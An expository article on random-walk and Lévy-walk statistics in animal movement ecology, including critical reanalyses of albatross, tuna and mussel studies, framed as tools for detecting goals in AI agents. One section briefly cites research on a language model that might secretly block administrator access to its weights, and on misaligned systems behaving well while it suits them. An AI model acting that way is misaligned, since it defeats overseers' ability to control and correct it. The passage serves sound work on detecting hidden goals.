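# Animal-movement statistics as tests of goal-directedness in AI agents

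## Directed movement, random movement and goals

Movement ecology is the study of how, where, when and why organisms move. Ecologists in this field work largely from position records, such as those from a collar or tag that logs an animal's location every few seconds or minutes. They compute statistics from these records to distinguish an animal that was travelling somewhere from one that was wandering or searching. Artificial agents that move through simulated worlds leave the same kind of record, often complete and free of measurement error. In both cases, the practical question is whether an observer can tell from the record alone if the animal or agent was pursuing a goal.

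An agent's movement is recorded as a trajectory, the sequence of its positions over time. Step length and turning angle describe most trajectories. Step length is the distance between one recorded position and the next or, in studies that first locate the turns, between one turn and the next. Turning angle is the change of heading from one step to the next. An agent that passes through the points (0, 0), (3, 4), (6, 8) and (10, 5) takes three steps of length 5, going straight on after the first and turning right by 90 degrees after the second. The observer chooses the recording interval. Meyer, Cherstvy and colleagues (2023), in *Directedeness, correlations, and daily cycles in springbok motion*, fitted eight springbok antelopes in Namibia with collars that logged a position every 15 minutes for up to 31 months. A step length in their data is the straight-line distance between an animal's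 positions 15 minutes apart, regardless of the route it took.

### The random-walk family

In the early 1900s, the malaria researcher Ronald Ross wanted to know how far from its birthplace a mosquito would die if it wandered over uniform country. He took the problem to the statistician Karl Pearson, and their exchange led to the random walk, a path of successive steps whose lengths and directions are drawn from probability distributions.

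In a simple random walk, every direction is equally likely at every step. Four successive compass headings might be 40, 310, 175 and 95 degrees, and knowing the last one does not help predict the next. This lack of memory is why it is called a "drunkard's walk".

In a correlated random walk, each heading tends to be close to the last, as in the sequence 40°, 52°, 47°, 30°. *Effect of sampling on the descriptive distributions of correlated random walks* (Bailey and Claridge, 2026) describes the strength of this tendency with a number between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the simple random walk and values near 1 give almost straight lines. The walker still has no preferred place or compass direction. As small turns accumulate, the influence of the starting direction fades until the walker is equally likely to face any direction (Codling, Plank and Benhamou, 2008, *Random walk models in biology*).

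In a biased random walk, the walker tends to move in a fixed direction or toward a fixed place. If the bias is toward due east (90 degrees), the headings might be 70, 130, 85 and 60 degrees. After the step at 130, a correlated walker would probably have stayed near 130, whereas the biased walker tends to turn back toward east. If the bias is toward a place, the preferred heading changes as the walker moves around it.

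*An integrated path for spatial capture–recapture and animal movement modeling* gives equations for all three. Write $x_t$ for the position at time $t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ for a random displacement:

- simple: $x_t = x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$
- correlated: $x_t = x_{t-1} + R\,(x_{t-1} - x_{t-2}) + \varepsilon_t$
- biased toward a place $a$: $x_t = x_{t-1} + b\,(a - x_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t$

$R$ shrinks the previous step and may rotate it, and $b$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the attraction. Without noise, a walker 100 metres from $a$ with $b = 0.2$ moves 20 metres toward it, then 16, then 12.8. Only the last equation includes a particular place, $a$. Many animals tend to keep their heading and are also biased in some direction. Ahmed, Bailey and Bonsall (2022), in *On random walk models as a baseline for animal movement*, list butterflies, salmon and seals among the animals ecologists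 have modelled with a biased and correlated walk. The Lévy walk, which has many short steps and a few very long ones, belongs to the same family.

The walks also spread at different rates. The usual measure is the mean squared displacement, the average squared distance from the starting point. In one dimension it equals $2Dt$ for a simple walk, where $D$ is the diffusion coefficient, and $u^2t^2 + 2Dt$ for a walk that drifts at speed $u$ in a fixed direction. With $D = 1$ and $u = 0.1$, the two values are 20 and 21 after 10 time units, and 2,000 and 12,000 after 1,000, so a short record can hide a weak bias. A short record can also make an unbiased walk look biased. A correlated walk holds its heading for a while, and over that period it spreads like a walk with a destination. *Dynamic Approach to Space and Habitat Use Based on Biased Random Bridges* describes this effect as a short-term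 "pseudo-drift". Bias toward a central place, by contrast, keeps the walker within a bounded area.

In these models, "random" describes what an observer can predict from the record and doesn't imply that the animal itself chooses its moves at random. *Movement patterns of Tenebrio beetles* points out that an animal could be a perfect automaton that reacts rigidly to cues and internal states, and an ecologist who did not know the rules might still do best to model it as random.

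Random walks serve mainly as null models, which are models of movement without the property under test. The observer checks whether the real trajectory differs from the null model by more than chance would allow. A false positive means finding a goal or search pattern where there is none, and a false negative means missing one that exists. The choice of null model can change the conclusion. If a beetle tends to walk straight ahead but has no destination, an observer who compares its path with a simple random walk will find far fewer sharp turns than expected, and may take that as evidence that the beetle was going somewhere. The same path is unremarkable when compared with a correlated walk. Since most animals tend to move forwards, the correlated walk has become a popular null model in animal studies.

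### Artificial agents and goals nobody stated

The artificial agents that matter most for these methods are reinforcement learners and language-model agents. A reinforcement learner discovers which actions yield the most reward by trying them, without being told which to take (Lewis, Fagan and colleagues, 2021, *Learning and Animal Movement*). Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop. A program describes the situation in text, the model writes an action, and the program carries it out and returns a new description.

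Both kinds of agent have an official objective, given in the reward or in the written instructions. But several goals can produce the same behaviour during training, and the goal an agent ends up with need not be the one its developers intended. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe monitoring for goals that might otherwise go undetected as a key aim of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Their example is a language model that tries to block administrator access to its own weights. Such a model would be unlikely to reveal what it was doing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that a system with misaligned goals could behave well for as long as good behaviour served those goals.

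Arghal and colleagues had a language model walk to a goal square on grids that also held a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. To detect this kind of attraction, an observer has to propose a candidate goal, a place or outcome that the agent may be pursuing, and then check how well the path fits it.

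### Four meanings of "purposeful"

*Search and navigation in dynamic environments* (Mueller and Fagan, 2008) sorts animal movement into three kinds by the information the animal uses. In non-oriented movement, the animal responds at most to nearby stimuli. In oriented movement, it heads toward a distant target it perceives, and in memory-based movement, it relies on remembering where a target is. Non-oriented movement includes both blind search and reflexes, so there are four senses in which an observer might call a path purposeful.

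**Blind search tuned to find targets.** Blind search uses no information about where the targets are, but it can still suit the environment very well. In *Foraging success under uncertainty*, Bartumeus, Campos and colleagues (2016) regard random search as a way to sample the surroundings when information is scarce. They use tracks of the nematode worm *C. elegans* to argue that an animal may pass through a poorly informed exploratory state between staying in an area and leaving it.

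*Optimal foraging strategies can be learned* (Muñoz-Gil, López-Incera et al., 2023) describes an artificial agent trained to search for targets. Its only input is the number of small steps it has taken since it last turned or found a target, and it chooses between going straight on and turning in a random direction. Each target found earns a reward of 1, after which the walk resumes at a set distance from that target. In one environment, the trained agent found targets about 20% faster than the best Lévy walk. When the restart distance was between 1 and 10 units, agents learned to turn more often after going exactly that far, which made them more likely to hit the same target again. Training fitted the search closely to the environment, but the agent never steered towards a target.

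The bacterium *E. coli* finds food through a reflex triggered by a local cue. It swims in nearly straight runs of about a second, broken by tumbles of about a tenth of a second that reorient it. It compares the current nutrient concentration with that of a moment ago and prolongs runs along which the concentration is rising, which produces a biased random walk toward food.

Tovazzi, Muñoz-Gil and Caraglio (2025), in *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis*, trained simulated particles to find a target without ever giving them its direction. Particles that sensed only their distance from the target, a stand-in for concentration, found it in about 20% of episodes after a million episodes of training, up from 0.6%. Particles that also received one bit indicating whether they were closer than a moment before reached 94% after half as much training.

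Some directed movement is travel toward something in view. Insects fly to traps that attract them by light or colour, and fish larvae head for a reef. Arghal and colleagues' language model is an artificial example, since the program gives it a text description of the whole grid, including the goal square. The current description contains everything the model needs to choose each move.

**Travel toward something remembered or represented.** Lewis and colleagues write that fruit-eating primates keep track of how productive different trees are. Wolves may use the time since their last visit to a place to decide whether to return.

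In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) found comparable behaviour in reinforcement-learning agents that had to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. The arena measured 96 by 96 cells, and the agents could see only a 9-by-11 window of it. They first explored in widening loops, then returned to food patches by direct routes. They had no explicit map, but they used a recurrent network, whose internal state carries information from one moment to the next. Performance fell substantially when the researchers replaced it with a network that lacked such a state.

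### From a statistic to a goal

Inferring a goal from a trajectory takes three steps. A statistic, such as a cluster of turning angles near zero, suggests a movement process, such as a correlated random walk. The process suggests what information the agent uses, which could be a local cue, a visible target, a memory or nothing at all. That use of information then suggests a goal. Any of these inferences can fail even if the other two are sound.

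The process inferred from a movement statistic depends on the time scale of the record. The springbok kept their headings over 15-minute steps but tended to reverse them over one-day steps, because they returned daily to preferred places. An observer with only the short steps would have modelled persistence and missed the attachment to places. Dropping positions from a record can also remove all sign of persistence. For a correlated walk with equal steps, Bailey and Claridge show that if the observer keeps only every second position, each new turning angle is the old one at that point plus or minus half of each neighbouring turn. The turns are independent, so their variance rises by half, and a standard deviation of 30 degrees becomes about 37. With still fewer positions, the path approaches a simple random walk. Pooling individuals can also hide a real destination. Codling and colleagues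 warn that when animals have different target directions, it is hard to tell a biased and correlated walk from one that is only correlated.

Even a correctly identified movement process may involve no use of information. Some micro-organisms are bottom-heavy, so gravity tips them upright and they swim upward in a biased random walk without seeking anything. The same process can also arise from quite different uses of information. In *Evolutionary foraging in grids*, Bhandari, Yazidi and colleagues (2026) evolved simulated foragers that, at half of their movement decisions on average, checked the surrounding area and headed straight for the nearest food if there was any. A model that only alternates between local diffusion and fast relocation, with no term for perception, fitted the foragers' paths almost perfectly (a mean adjusted $R^2$ above 0.99). The researchers caution that this fit is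 not evidence that the agents implement the model.

Experiments can distinguish between strategies that path statistics cannot tell apart. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a track on which mice and artificial agents must stop at a reward zone. They can stop at a visible cue or work out their position from their own movement. Both strategies can end at the same spot, but an experimenter can find out whether an animal or agent can do without the cue by removing it.

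The last link, from information to goal, has drawn the most philosophical criticism. Rajcic and Søgaard consider a mouse that walks steadily to a piece of cheese. The walk does not show whether its goal is this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They also describe mazes in which pursuit cannot be distinguished from wandering because every route is equally good. One has no cheese, and in another the target is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They conclude that goal-directedness, roughly the degree to which the pursuit of some outcome explains behaviour, cannot be an objective measure and only reflects how well a formal model fits the system. The maze cases seem too weak to support that conclusion, because an observer can choose a maze in which some routes are better than others. The cheese example is harder to answer because, although an experimenter can swap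 the cheese and watch what the mouse does, there is always a finer distinction left to test.

Even when an agent certainly has a goal, its path may be a poor guide to what that goal is. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports that the best trained model identified an agent's goal correctly 14% of the time from the first tenth of its path and 56% of the time from the whole path.

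Weak ability also causes false negatives. In Arghal and colleagues' experiments, a language model was told to reach the goal square in every grid, but it chose fewer optimal moves as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. An observer who took efficient routes as the mark of a goal would have concluded that the model was less goal-directed on the harder grids, when it may just have been worse at finding the way.

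## Fitting Lévy walks to step lengths

A Lévy walk is a model of blind search. At each turn the walker picks a new direction at random and draws a step length from a power law, in which the probability of a length $l$ is proportional to $l^{-\mu}$. If $\mu$ is 2, doubling the length makes a step four times rarer at any length. The usual alternative, an exponential distribution, has a typical scale, so the effect of doubling depends on the length. With a mean of 1 metre, steps of 2 metres are about 2.7 times rarer than steps of 1 metre, but steps of 20 metres are about 22,000 times rarer than steps of 10 metres.

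The exponent of a Lévy walk is greater than 1 and at most 3. At 1 or below, the probabilities would add up to infinity. Above 3, long steps are so rare that the variance of the step lengths is finite, and over many steps the walk spreads like a simple random walk. Some writers use "Lévy flight" only for a version in which the walker jumps instantly between points, but ecologists use the two names almost interchangeably.

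Ecologists adopted the Lévy walk because of a theoretical result about random walks with independent steps. Walks with an exponent near 2 find the most targets when the targets are sparse, can't be sensed from a distance and can be visited again. Some biologists then proposed that natural selection has produced Lévy walks in animals whose prey is sparse, and exponential steps where prey is plentiful. On this view, a good fit is a sign that an animal is searching without a destination. Humphries, Weimerskirch and Sims (2013), in *A new approach for objective identification of turns and steps*, did not expect albatrosses following a smell to fit a Lévy walk, since those birds were heading for something.

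### The procedure on ten steps

The observer first cuts the path into steps, which is easy for some animals. Pyke (2015), in *Understanding Movements of Organisms*, cites bumblebees that flew an average of about 40 centimetres between flower clusters, and each of those flights is a natural step. Pyke also cites a study that located bumblebees every 0.02 seconds, where the average step was about half a centimetre, less than half the length of the bee.

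The next step is to choose a minimum length, $l_{min}$, because the Lévy hypothesis concerns the distribution's long tail and short movements may follow other rules. A common method is to test every observed length as the minimum and keep the one above which a power law best fits the data. Because this can result in a fit to only a small part of the data, Humphries and colleagues penalized fits that covered a reduced range.

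Maximum likelihood then gives the exponent. It picks the value of $\mu$ under which the observed steps would have been most probable. For $n$ steps $l_1, \dots, l_n$ at or above the minimum, the density and the log-likelihood are

$$f(l) = (\mu-1)\,l_{min}^{\,\mu-1}\,l^{-\mu}$$

$$\ln L = n\ln(\mu-1) + n(\mu-1)\ln l_{min} - \mu\sum_i \ln l_i$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\mu$ to zero gives

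$$\mu = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(l_i/l_{min})}$$

Suppose the steps are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 15 and 40, with $l_{min} = 1$. Their natural logarithms add up to 14.26, so $\mu = 1 + 10/14.26 = 1.70$. This exponent is in the Lévy range, but that alone is not evidence for a Lévy walk, because the formula returns an exponent for almost any list of numbers.

To test whether a power law describes the steps well, the observer fits rival distributions to the same data. Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (2007), in *Revisiting Lévy flight search patterns of wandering albatrosses, bumblebees and deer*, recommended including at least the exponential, $f(l) = \lambda e^{-\lambda(l - l_{min})}$, which describes a walker with the same chance of stopping at every moment. The best-fitting $\lambda$ is 1 divided by the mean excess over the minimum, here $1/7.3 = 0.137$. A truncated power law has an upper limit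 as well as a lower one, which is more realistic because no animal can take arbitrarily long steps. A mixture of exponentials describes a walker that alternates between short-step and long-step modes, but even a mixture of two has three parameters, too many to fit to ten steps.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC), used here to compare the fits, is $2K - 2\ln L$, where $K$ is the number of estimated parameters and $L$ is the model's maximum likelihood. Lower values are better. The upper limit of the truncated power law below is set to the longest step and counts as a second parameter.

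| Model | All ten steps | AIC | Without the step of 40 | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | $\mu = 1.70$ | 57.61 | $\mu = 1.85$ | 44.03 |
| Exponential | $\lambda = 0.137$ | 61.76 | $\lambda = 0.265$ | 43.92 |
| Truncated power law | $\mu = 1.38$ | 57.05 | $\mu = 1.30$ | 42.59 |

With all ten steps, the power law's AIC is 4.15 lower than the exponential's. Ecologists often convert such differences into Akaike weights, which are proportional to $e^{-\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is a model's AIC minus the lowest AIC, and add up to 1. For these two models alone, the weights are 0.89 for the power law and 0.11 for the exponential. The truncated power law does slightly better than either, with a much lower exponent than the power law, so an exponent means little unless the observer also reports which model was fitted.

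The power law leads the exponential only because of the step of 40. Under the fitted exponential, about one step in 200 would be that long, compared with one in 13 under the power law. Without that step, the exponential is ahead of the power law by 0.1, and the truncated power law leads both by less than 1.5, too little to choose among the three. Rare long steps carry most of the information about a power-law tail, so a single faulty record can make the data look like a Lévy walk.

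AIC only ranks the candidate models, and the best of them may still fit poorly, so the last stage tests absolute fit. Four of the ten steps are no longer than 2. The fitted power law predicts 39% of steps in that range and the exponential 13%. The largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative proportions is 0.20 for the power law and 0.27 for the exponential. With only ten steps, chance produces gaps of this size fairly often, so the test rejects neither model. For real data sets, Humphries and colleagues generated artificial samples from the fitted model to see how large a gap chance would produce. In this test a high p-value means the data are consistent with the model, and they accepted fits with p-values above 0.1.

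The calculation above treats lengths as continuous, but an agent on a grid can only take steps of whole-number length. Fitting the matching discrete power law to the same ten steps gives an exponent of 1.52.

Many earlier studies used a simpler method, which was to fit a line to a histogram of step lengths on logarithmic axes, where a power law appears as a straight line with slope $-\mu$. For the ten steps, after dividing each count by the width of its bin, this gives an exponent of 1.24 with bins that double in width (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on) and 1.42 with bins that triple. The regression has to leave out the empty bin from 16 to 32, because zero has no logarithm, and it gives the bin with the single step of 40 as much weight as a bin with three steps. Even so, the line through the doubling bins explains 98% of the variance. Many relationships look straight on logarithmic axes,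 so a researcher who fits only a power law can't tell whether another distribution would fit better.

### The wandering albatross

The best-known claim of a Lévy walk in an animal used this graphical method. In 1992, researchers on Bird Island, South Georgia, fitted five wandering albatrosses with salt-water loggers, worn on one leg, that recorded what proportion of each hour the bird spent sitting on the sea. *Levy flight search patterns of wandering albatrosses* (Viswanathan, Afanasyev and colleagues, 1996) treated each unbroken run of dry hours as one flight, assuming that the birds landed only to feed. Its "step lengths" are therefore durations, to the nearest hour. The histogram of 363 flights from 19 foraging trips had a slope of about 2 on logarithmic axes, matching the exponent that theory later identified as optimal.

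Five of the six researchers who claimed in 1996 that wandering albatrosses make Lévy flights also co-wrote the 2007 paper that overturned the claim. The 1996 analysis had counted the time a bird's logger stayed dry as flight. But the loggers started recording when someone switched them on at a computer, so the first dry spell could include time the bird spent on its nest. Six of the trips also had satellite positions, which Viswanathan and colleagues did not have in 1996. On one of those trips, the first dry spell lasted 46 hours, but the bird did not leave the island until 41 hours after the logger was switched on, so its first flight took only 5 hours. On the other five, the first dry spells lasted 23 to 69 hours, but the flights within them lasted 4 hours or less.

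For the 13 trips without satellite positions, Edwards and colleagues removed the first and last dry spells. These included the 14 longest dry spells on those trips, which ran from 21 to 99 hours. The longest flight in the corrected data lasted 20 hours, and the points on the logarithmic plot now followed a curve. If the birds were making Lévy flights, the removal should have made little difference, because the first and last flights are no different from the others in that model.

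Edwards and colleagues also analysed new data from 20 albatrosses tagged in 2004, which made 1,416 flights timed to within 10 seconds. The longest lasted 14.9 hours. A gamma distribution fitted these flights well (P = 0.83 in a goodness-of-fit test). Its density is proportional to $y^{-0.69}e^{-0.41y}$, where $y$ is the flight time in hours beyond the first 30 seconds. The exponential factor dominates for long flights, as it would if the birds met prey at random with a constant low probability. The power of 0.69 is below the Lévy range, so this distribution is not a truncated Lévy walk. The birds might still spread faster than a simple random walk, but only if they held their heading or showed some other persistence over time.

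The same paper re-examined two other well-known cases, deer and bumblebees. The deer data measured how long a deer spent cropping and processing food at one feeding site, not how it moved. The exponential had an Akaike weight of 0.9994 for 141 foraging times in unfenced areas and 0.95 for 112 in fenced areas. One bumblebee data set had only 25 values and supported neither model. The other had 129 and gave the power law a weight of 0.78, but that advantage disappeared when Edwards and colleagues slightly relaxed the assumption that no flight could exceed the plotted range.

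Humphries, Weimerskirch and colleagues (2012), in *Foraging success of biological Levy flights recorded in situ*, returned to the dispute over albatrosses with better instruments, combining GPS tracks with records of prey capture. They measured steps from one landing on the water to the next and reported both Lévy and Brownian (exponential) patterns in wandering and black-browed albatrosses, though a truncated power law was the best fit for only 4 of the 27 wandering albatrosses. During Lévy movements, the wandering albatrosses caught nearly four times the prey they needed each day. This suggests that albatrosses can forage successfully this way, but it doesn't show that a different pattern would have done worse in the same waters.

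A year later, Humphries, Weimerskirch and Sims analysed the same 27 tracks without using the landings. They treated east–west and north–south movements separately and began a new step whenever the bird reversed direction along that axis. A truncated power law fitted best on both axes for 20 birds and on one axis for 6 more, and the exponential never fitted best.

The rise from 15% to 74% of birds came entirely from a new definition of a step. Humphries and colleagues attribute it to sample size, arguing that the birds landed too seldom to reveal a power law. That is plausible, but the new definition also changes what is measured, from the time between landings in the 2007 reanalysis to the shape of the flight path. An albatross could have gamma-distributed flight times and power-law distances between reversals of direction, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other.

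The evidence for the new result is mixed. Merging steps and applying the minimum length removed about 69% of the data points on average. If a bird performs a Lévy walk in the plane, the exponents for the two axes should agree. They differed by less than 10% for 7 of the 20 birds, but by as much as 63% for one. But the turning angles were uniform, as the model requires, and a mixture of exponentials fitted better in only 4 of the 20 cases.

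Later writers still disagree. *Lévy patterns in seabirds are multifaceted describing both spatial and temporal patterning* (2016) accepts that wandering albatrosses perform Lévy flights "after all". Johnson, Boersch-Supan and colleagues (2017), in *Changing measurements or changing movements*, call the evidence for Lévy flights in nature "decidedly mixed", and Pyke considers it "weak to non-existent".

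### Tuna, mussels and the wrong likelihood

Likelihood methods avoid the problems of histograms only if the researcher calculates the right likelihood. In *Scaling laws of marine predator search behaviour*, Sims, Southall and colleagues (2008) analysed over a million changes in depth recorded by electronic tags on seven species. They reported Lévy-like movement in five: Atlantic cod, basking sharks, bigeye tuna, leatherback turtles and Magellanic penguins.

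Edwards, Freeman and colleagues (2012), in *Incorrect Likelihood Methods Were Used to Infer Scaling Laws*, obtained the tuna data, 29,900 minute-to-minute changes in depth pooled from three fish. With standard likelihoods, the AIC was 236,256 for the power law and 232,599 for the exponential. The difference of 3,657 in favor of the exponential gives the power law an Akaike weight of zero. Two of the original four methods had given the power law a weight above 0.999.

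The original calculation had used the likelihood of a regression. In one of its versions, Sims and colleagues ranked the steps from longest to shortest, plotted the logarithm of the rank against the length and fitted a straight line to represent the exponential. They then calculated the likelihood from the scatter of the points around that line, assuming Gaussian errors. But the ranks are the integers from 1 to 29,900, which have no random error, and the hypothesis was about the probability of drawing these step lengths from an exponential distribution. The regression gave the exponential a log-likelihood of about +29,017, whereas the AIC above implies a correct value of about −116,300.

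Such a regression also doesn't force the probabilities to add up to 1. For another data set with 1,025 steps, the fitted exponential predicted only about 400 at or above the minimum length, although by definition all of them are. Sims and colleagues also fitted a quadratic curve, which they described as intermediate between the two models, and it was the best fit for the tuna. Its density is negative over part of the range, so it predicts 25,603 steps longer than one length and 25,801 longer than a greater length, which is impossible. Without the quadratic, even the faulty ranking method would have ranked the exponential first.

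The exponential distribution did not fit the tuna data either. It underestimated the number of long moves, while the power law overestimated it. One test of absolute fit gave a statistic of 41,532 with 82 degrees of freedom, whereas a model that fit well would give a value near 82. Edwards and colleagues did not reanalyse the other species, so their result removes the support for Lévy movement only in the tuna.

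The mussel study by de Jager, Weissing and colleagues (2011) contained a version of the same mistake, which they corrected in an erratum. They defined a step as the distance between successive changes of direction. The corrected data set is large, with 6,996 steps ranging nearly 600-fold, from about 0.2 to 119 millimetres. Edwards and colleagues agreed that a truncated power law with an exponent of 1.87 fitted the data far better than an exponential, with Akaike weights of 1 and 0. But when they tested the absolute fit of the truncated power law, they rejected it for every choice of bin widths.

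Comparing more models then changed the ranking as well. Jansen, Mashanova and Petrovskii (2012) fitted mixtures of exponentials to the mussel data, and a mixture of three did best. In their reply, de Jager and colleagues analysed eight mussels separately, and the truncated power law had an Akaike weight of at most 0.054 for every mussel. They described the further improvement from the mixtures as small, but the weights in their own table contradict this. Comparing a power law with a single exponential is therefore too weak a test, because the power law can fit decisively better and still be wrong.

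The error did not always favour Lévy walks. Edwards and colleagues found a similar regression-based AIC in a study that had concluded against Lévy walks in Australian desert ants.

### Too narrow a range

Over a short range of lengths, a power law can be hard to tell from other curves. On logarithmic axes, the slope of an exponential with a mean of 10 steepens in proportion to the length, from 1 at length 10 to 2 at length 20 and 3 at length 30. Someone with only the steps between 10 and 30 could fit a line with a slope well inside the Lévy range, even though every step came from an exponential. A common rule of thumb is to require a straight line over at least two orders of magnitude, meaning that the longest steps are at least a hundred times the shortest.

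Few published power-law fits to step lengths cover two orders of magnitude. Humphries, Queiroz and colleagues (2010) divided the dive records of 14 species of open-ocean fish into 129 sections. They excluded 35 sections after visual inspection because no candidate distribution fitted them. A truncated power law was the best fit for 66 of the remaining 94, but Edwards and colleagues counted only 7 sections in which that fit covered two orders of magnitude.

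The upper limit was also a problem because the 2010 study chose it to improve the fit. In 28 of the 66 sections, the limit was shorter than the longest recorded step. In one tuna section the fit stopped at 466 metres, although the fish had moved 1,531 metres in one step. Edwards and colleagues object that this discards the long steps that the Lévy hypothesis is about. Fixing the limit at the longest recorded step assumes that no longer step was possible. That assumption is unlikely to be true, and it biased the comparison towards the power law in the deer and bumblebee data.

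In an earlier reanalysis, Edwards (2011) compared the original power law with three other simple models on 17 data sets from seven studies that had reported Lévy flights. The power law failed on 16 of the data sets. The exception came from a single grey seal and contained 71 daily distances between 7.5 and 78 kilometres, a range of only about tenfold.

Edwards and colleagues recommend fitting one distribution with a power-law tail to all the steps, instead of searching for a minimum length. *Generalized Pareto for Pattern-Oriented Random Walk Modelling of Organisms' Movements* (2015) partly does this. It fits a flexible family of curves to the GPS tracks of two boobies and two cormorants, recorded once a second. All four tracks had exponents between 1 and 3. The version with an upper limit fit more of the moves than the other models did, but still only 50% to 70% of them.

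### Sampling intervals and turns

A tracking device that records at fixed intervals may not capture an animal's actual steps. If an animal walks straight for 40 minutes, a device that records its position every 10 minutes divides the walk into four equal steps. If the animal makes ten one-minute walks in different directions, the device records a single step. *Sampling rate and misidentification of Lévy and non-Lévy movement paths* (Plank and Codling, 2009) simulated Lévy and non-Lévy walks and kept only some of the positions. Depending on the sampling rate, each kind of walk could look like the other. True Lévy walks were hardest to recognise with certainty at an exponent of 2, the theoretically optimal value.

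Johnson and colleagues tested the two generations of albatross logger in a similar way. They simulated 160 data sets of 3,000 flight times each, drawn from four known distributions, and passed them through virtual loggers that recorded every hour or every 10 seconds. With 10-second records, the correct distribution was almost always rated the most probable. With hourly records, parameter estimates were poor if typical flights were shorter than about five hours, even when the likelihood accounted for the logger's rounding. Real albatross flights can be that short. On the six 1992 trips with satellite positions, the first flights lasted five hours or less after time on the nest was excluded.

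Bradshaw and colleagues (2007) simulated Lévy flights with maximum daily steps of 1, 10 and 100 kilometres, then added the location errors of various tracking technologies. The errors made the Lévy pattern harder to detect.

If the record is finer than the animal's own steps, the observer has to join short segments into steps, which requires a rule for what counts as a turn. Suppose an animal makes five moves of 10 metres, with turns of 50, 20, 100 and 140 degrees between them. If only turns of more than 45 degrees end a step, the steps are 10, 20, 10 and 10 metres long, measured along the path. With a threshold of 90 degrees they are 30, 10 and 10 metres, and with 135 degrees they are 40 and 10. A higher threshold joins more segments, which lengthens the tail of the step-length distribution.

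The choice of turning-angle threshold alone can decide whether an animal is classified as a Lévy walker. When Humphries and colleagues applied these three thresholds to 27 albatross tracks, a truncated power law fitted 4, 17 and 25 tracks respectively. They found no biological reason to prefer 135 degrees, so they used reversals along a single axis instead.

Reversals remove the arbitrary angle but not the risk of a false positive. Codling and Plank (2011), in *Turn designation, sampling rate and the misidentification of power laws*, simulated three kinds of data that contained no Lévy walk:

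- a walker that switched between different correlated random walks
- pooled steps from correlated random walks with different degrees of persistence
- correlated random walks in three dimensions, recorded along one dimension only

All three could be mistaken for power laws under maximum likelihood and Akaike weights, and how likely this was depended on the sampling rate and the turn rule. The last of the three applies to a diving fish with a depth tag, and it resembles the single-axis analysis of the albatrosses. A walker that merely tends to keep its heading, the popular null model for animal movement, can therefore appear to search optimally.

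Humphries and colleagues tested their method on simulated tracks. It correctly identified every truncated power law, even after they lowered the resolution, removed positions and added gaps. It also recognised exponential walks and a mixture of exponentials along a single axis. These checks suggest that the method seldom misses a real Lévy walk. They are less reassuring about false positives, because Codling and Plank's counterexamples were correlated walks. Humphries and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds steps and turns but does not directly show what process produced them.

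Artificial agents usually leave records without location errors or gaps, but an observer still has to choose the rule for identifying turns, the minimum step length and the competing models, and each choice can change the result. Johnson and colleagues advise ecologists to test a planned analysis on synthetic data before collecting real data. An observer can easily do the same for an artificial agent by simulating correlated random walks with the agent's own turning angles, cutting them into steps by the same rule and counting how many are misclassified as Lévy walks.

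## What produces Lévy-like paths

If a power law fits an agent's step lengths well, over a wide range and better than any rival distribution, what this implies about purpose still depends on the process that produced the steps. Several processes can produce such steps, including one in which every step leads to a known destination.

### The Lévy foraging hypothesis

The Lévy foraging hypothesis is the proposal that natural selection has produced Lévy walks. Its theoretical basis is a model that Viswanathan, Buldyrev and colleagues published in 1999. In the model, a searcher moves at constant speed among motionless, randomly scattered targets. It goes straight to any target within its detection radius. If there is none, it makes a Lévy walk and watches for targets on the way.

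The best exponent depends on what happens to a target after the searcher finds it. If the target is gone for good, moving in a straight line is best because it never leads back over searched ground. The 1999 paper and *Inverse square Lévy walks are not optimal search strategies for d≥2* (Levernier, Textor and colleagues, 2020) agree on this case. If the target reappears at once in the same place, the searcher can gain by staying close to it. The 1999 paper put the optimal exponent at 2 for this case.

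The hypothesis applies only to blind search, because the steps of a true Lévy walk are independent and cannot be influenced by memory or distant cues. Such a walk would therefore be evidence that the walker is not travelling to a known goal. The walker could still have a goal, since a hungry animal may search blindly for food.

### The dispute over the best exponent

If an exponent of 2 were the best for searching, finding it in an animal would suggest that the movement has a function. Levernier and colleagues accept the 1999 result for a searcher on a line but reject it for two or more dimensions. Write $\eta$ for the number of targets found per unit time, $\rho$ for the density of targets and $\mu$ for the exponent. When targets are sparse, their calculation gives

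- on a line: $\eta \propto \rho^{(3-\mu)/2}$ for $\mu$ below 2, and $\eta \propto \rho^{(\mu-1)/2}$ for $\mu$ above 2
- in two or more dimensions: $\eta \propto \rho$ for every $\mu$ between 1 and 3

If the targets on a line become 100 times sparser, a walker with an exponent of 2 finds them about 10 times less often, while one with an exponent of 1.4 or 2.6 finds them about 40 times less often. The advantage of 2 therefore keeps growing as targets become sparser. On a plane, the same change makes a walker with any exponent find targets 100 times less often, so the best exponent has only a limited advantage.

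In their simulations on a plane, the best exponent could fall almost anywhere in the Lévy range, depending on how far from the last target the searcher restarted and on the typical length of its short steps. The 1999 paper missed this because its two-dimensional simulations used a single target density, so they could not show how the capture rate changes with density.

Levernier and colleagues found an optimum at 2 in one special case, where the searcher restarts at the edge of the last target's detection radius and its shortest steps are much smaller than that radius. Buldyrev and colleagues defended the original result in a published comment, and Levernier and colleagues replied. The latest defense, *Lévy walkers inside spherical shells with absorbing boundaries* (Caramês, Matos and colleagues, 2026), concerns the same special case. It replaces the field of targets with a ring whose inner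 edge represents the target just found and whose outer edge represents all the others. For a walker that starts very close to the inner edge, that edge is effectively a straight wall, so the mathematics of one-dimensional search applies.

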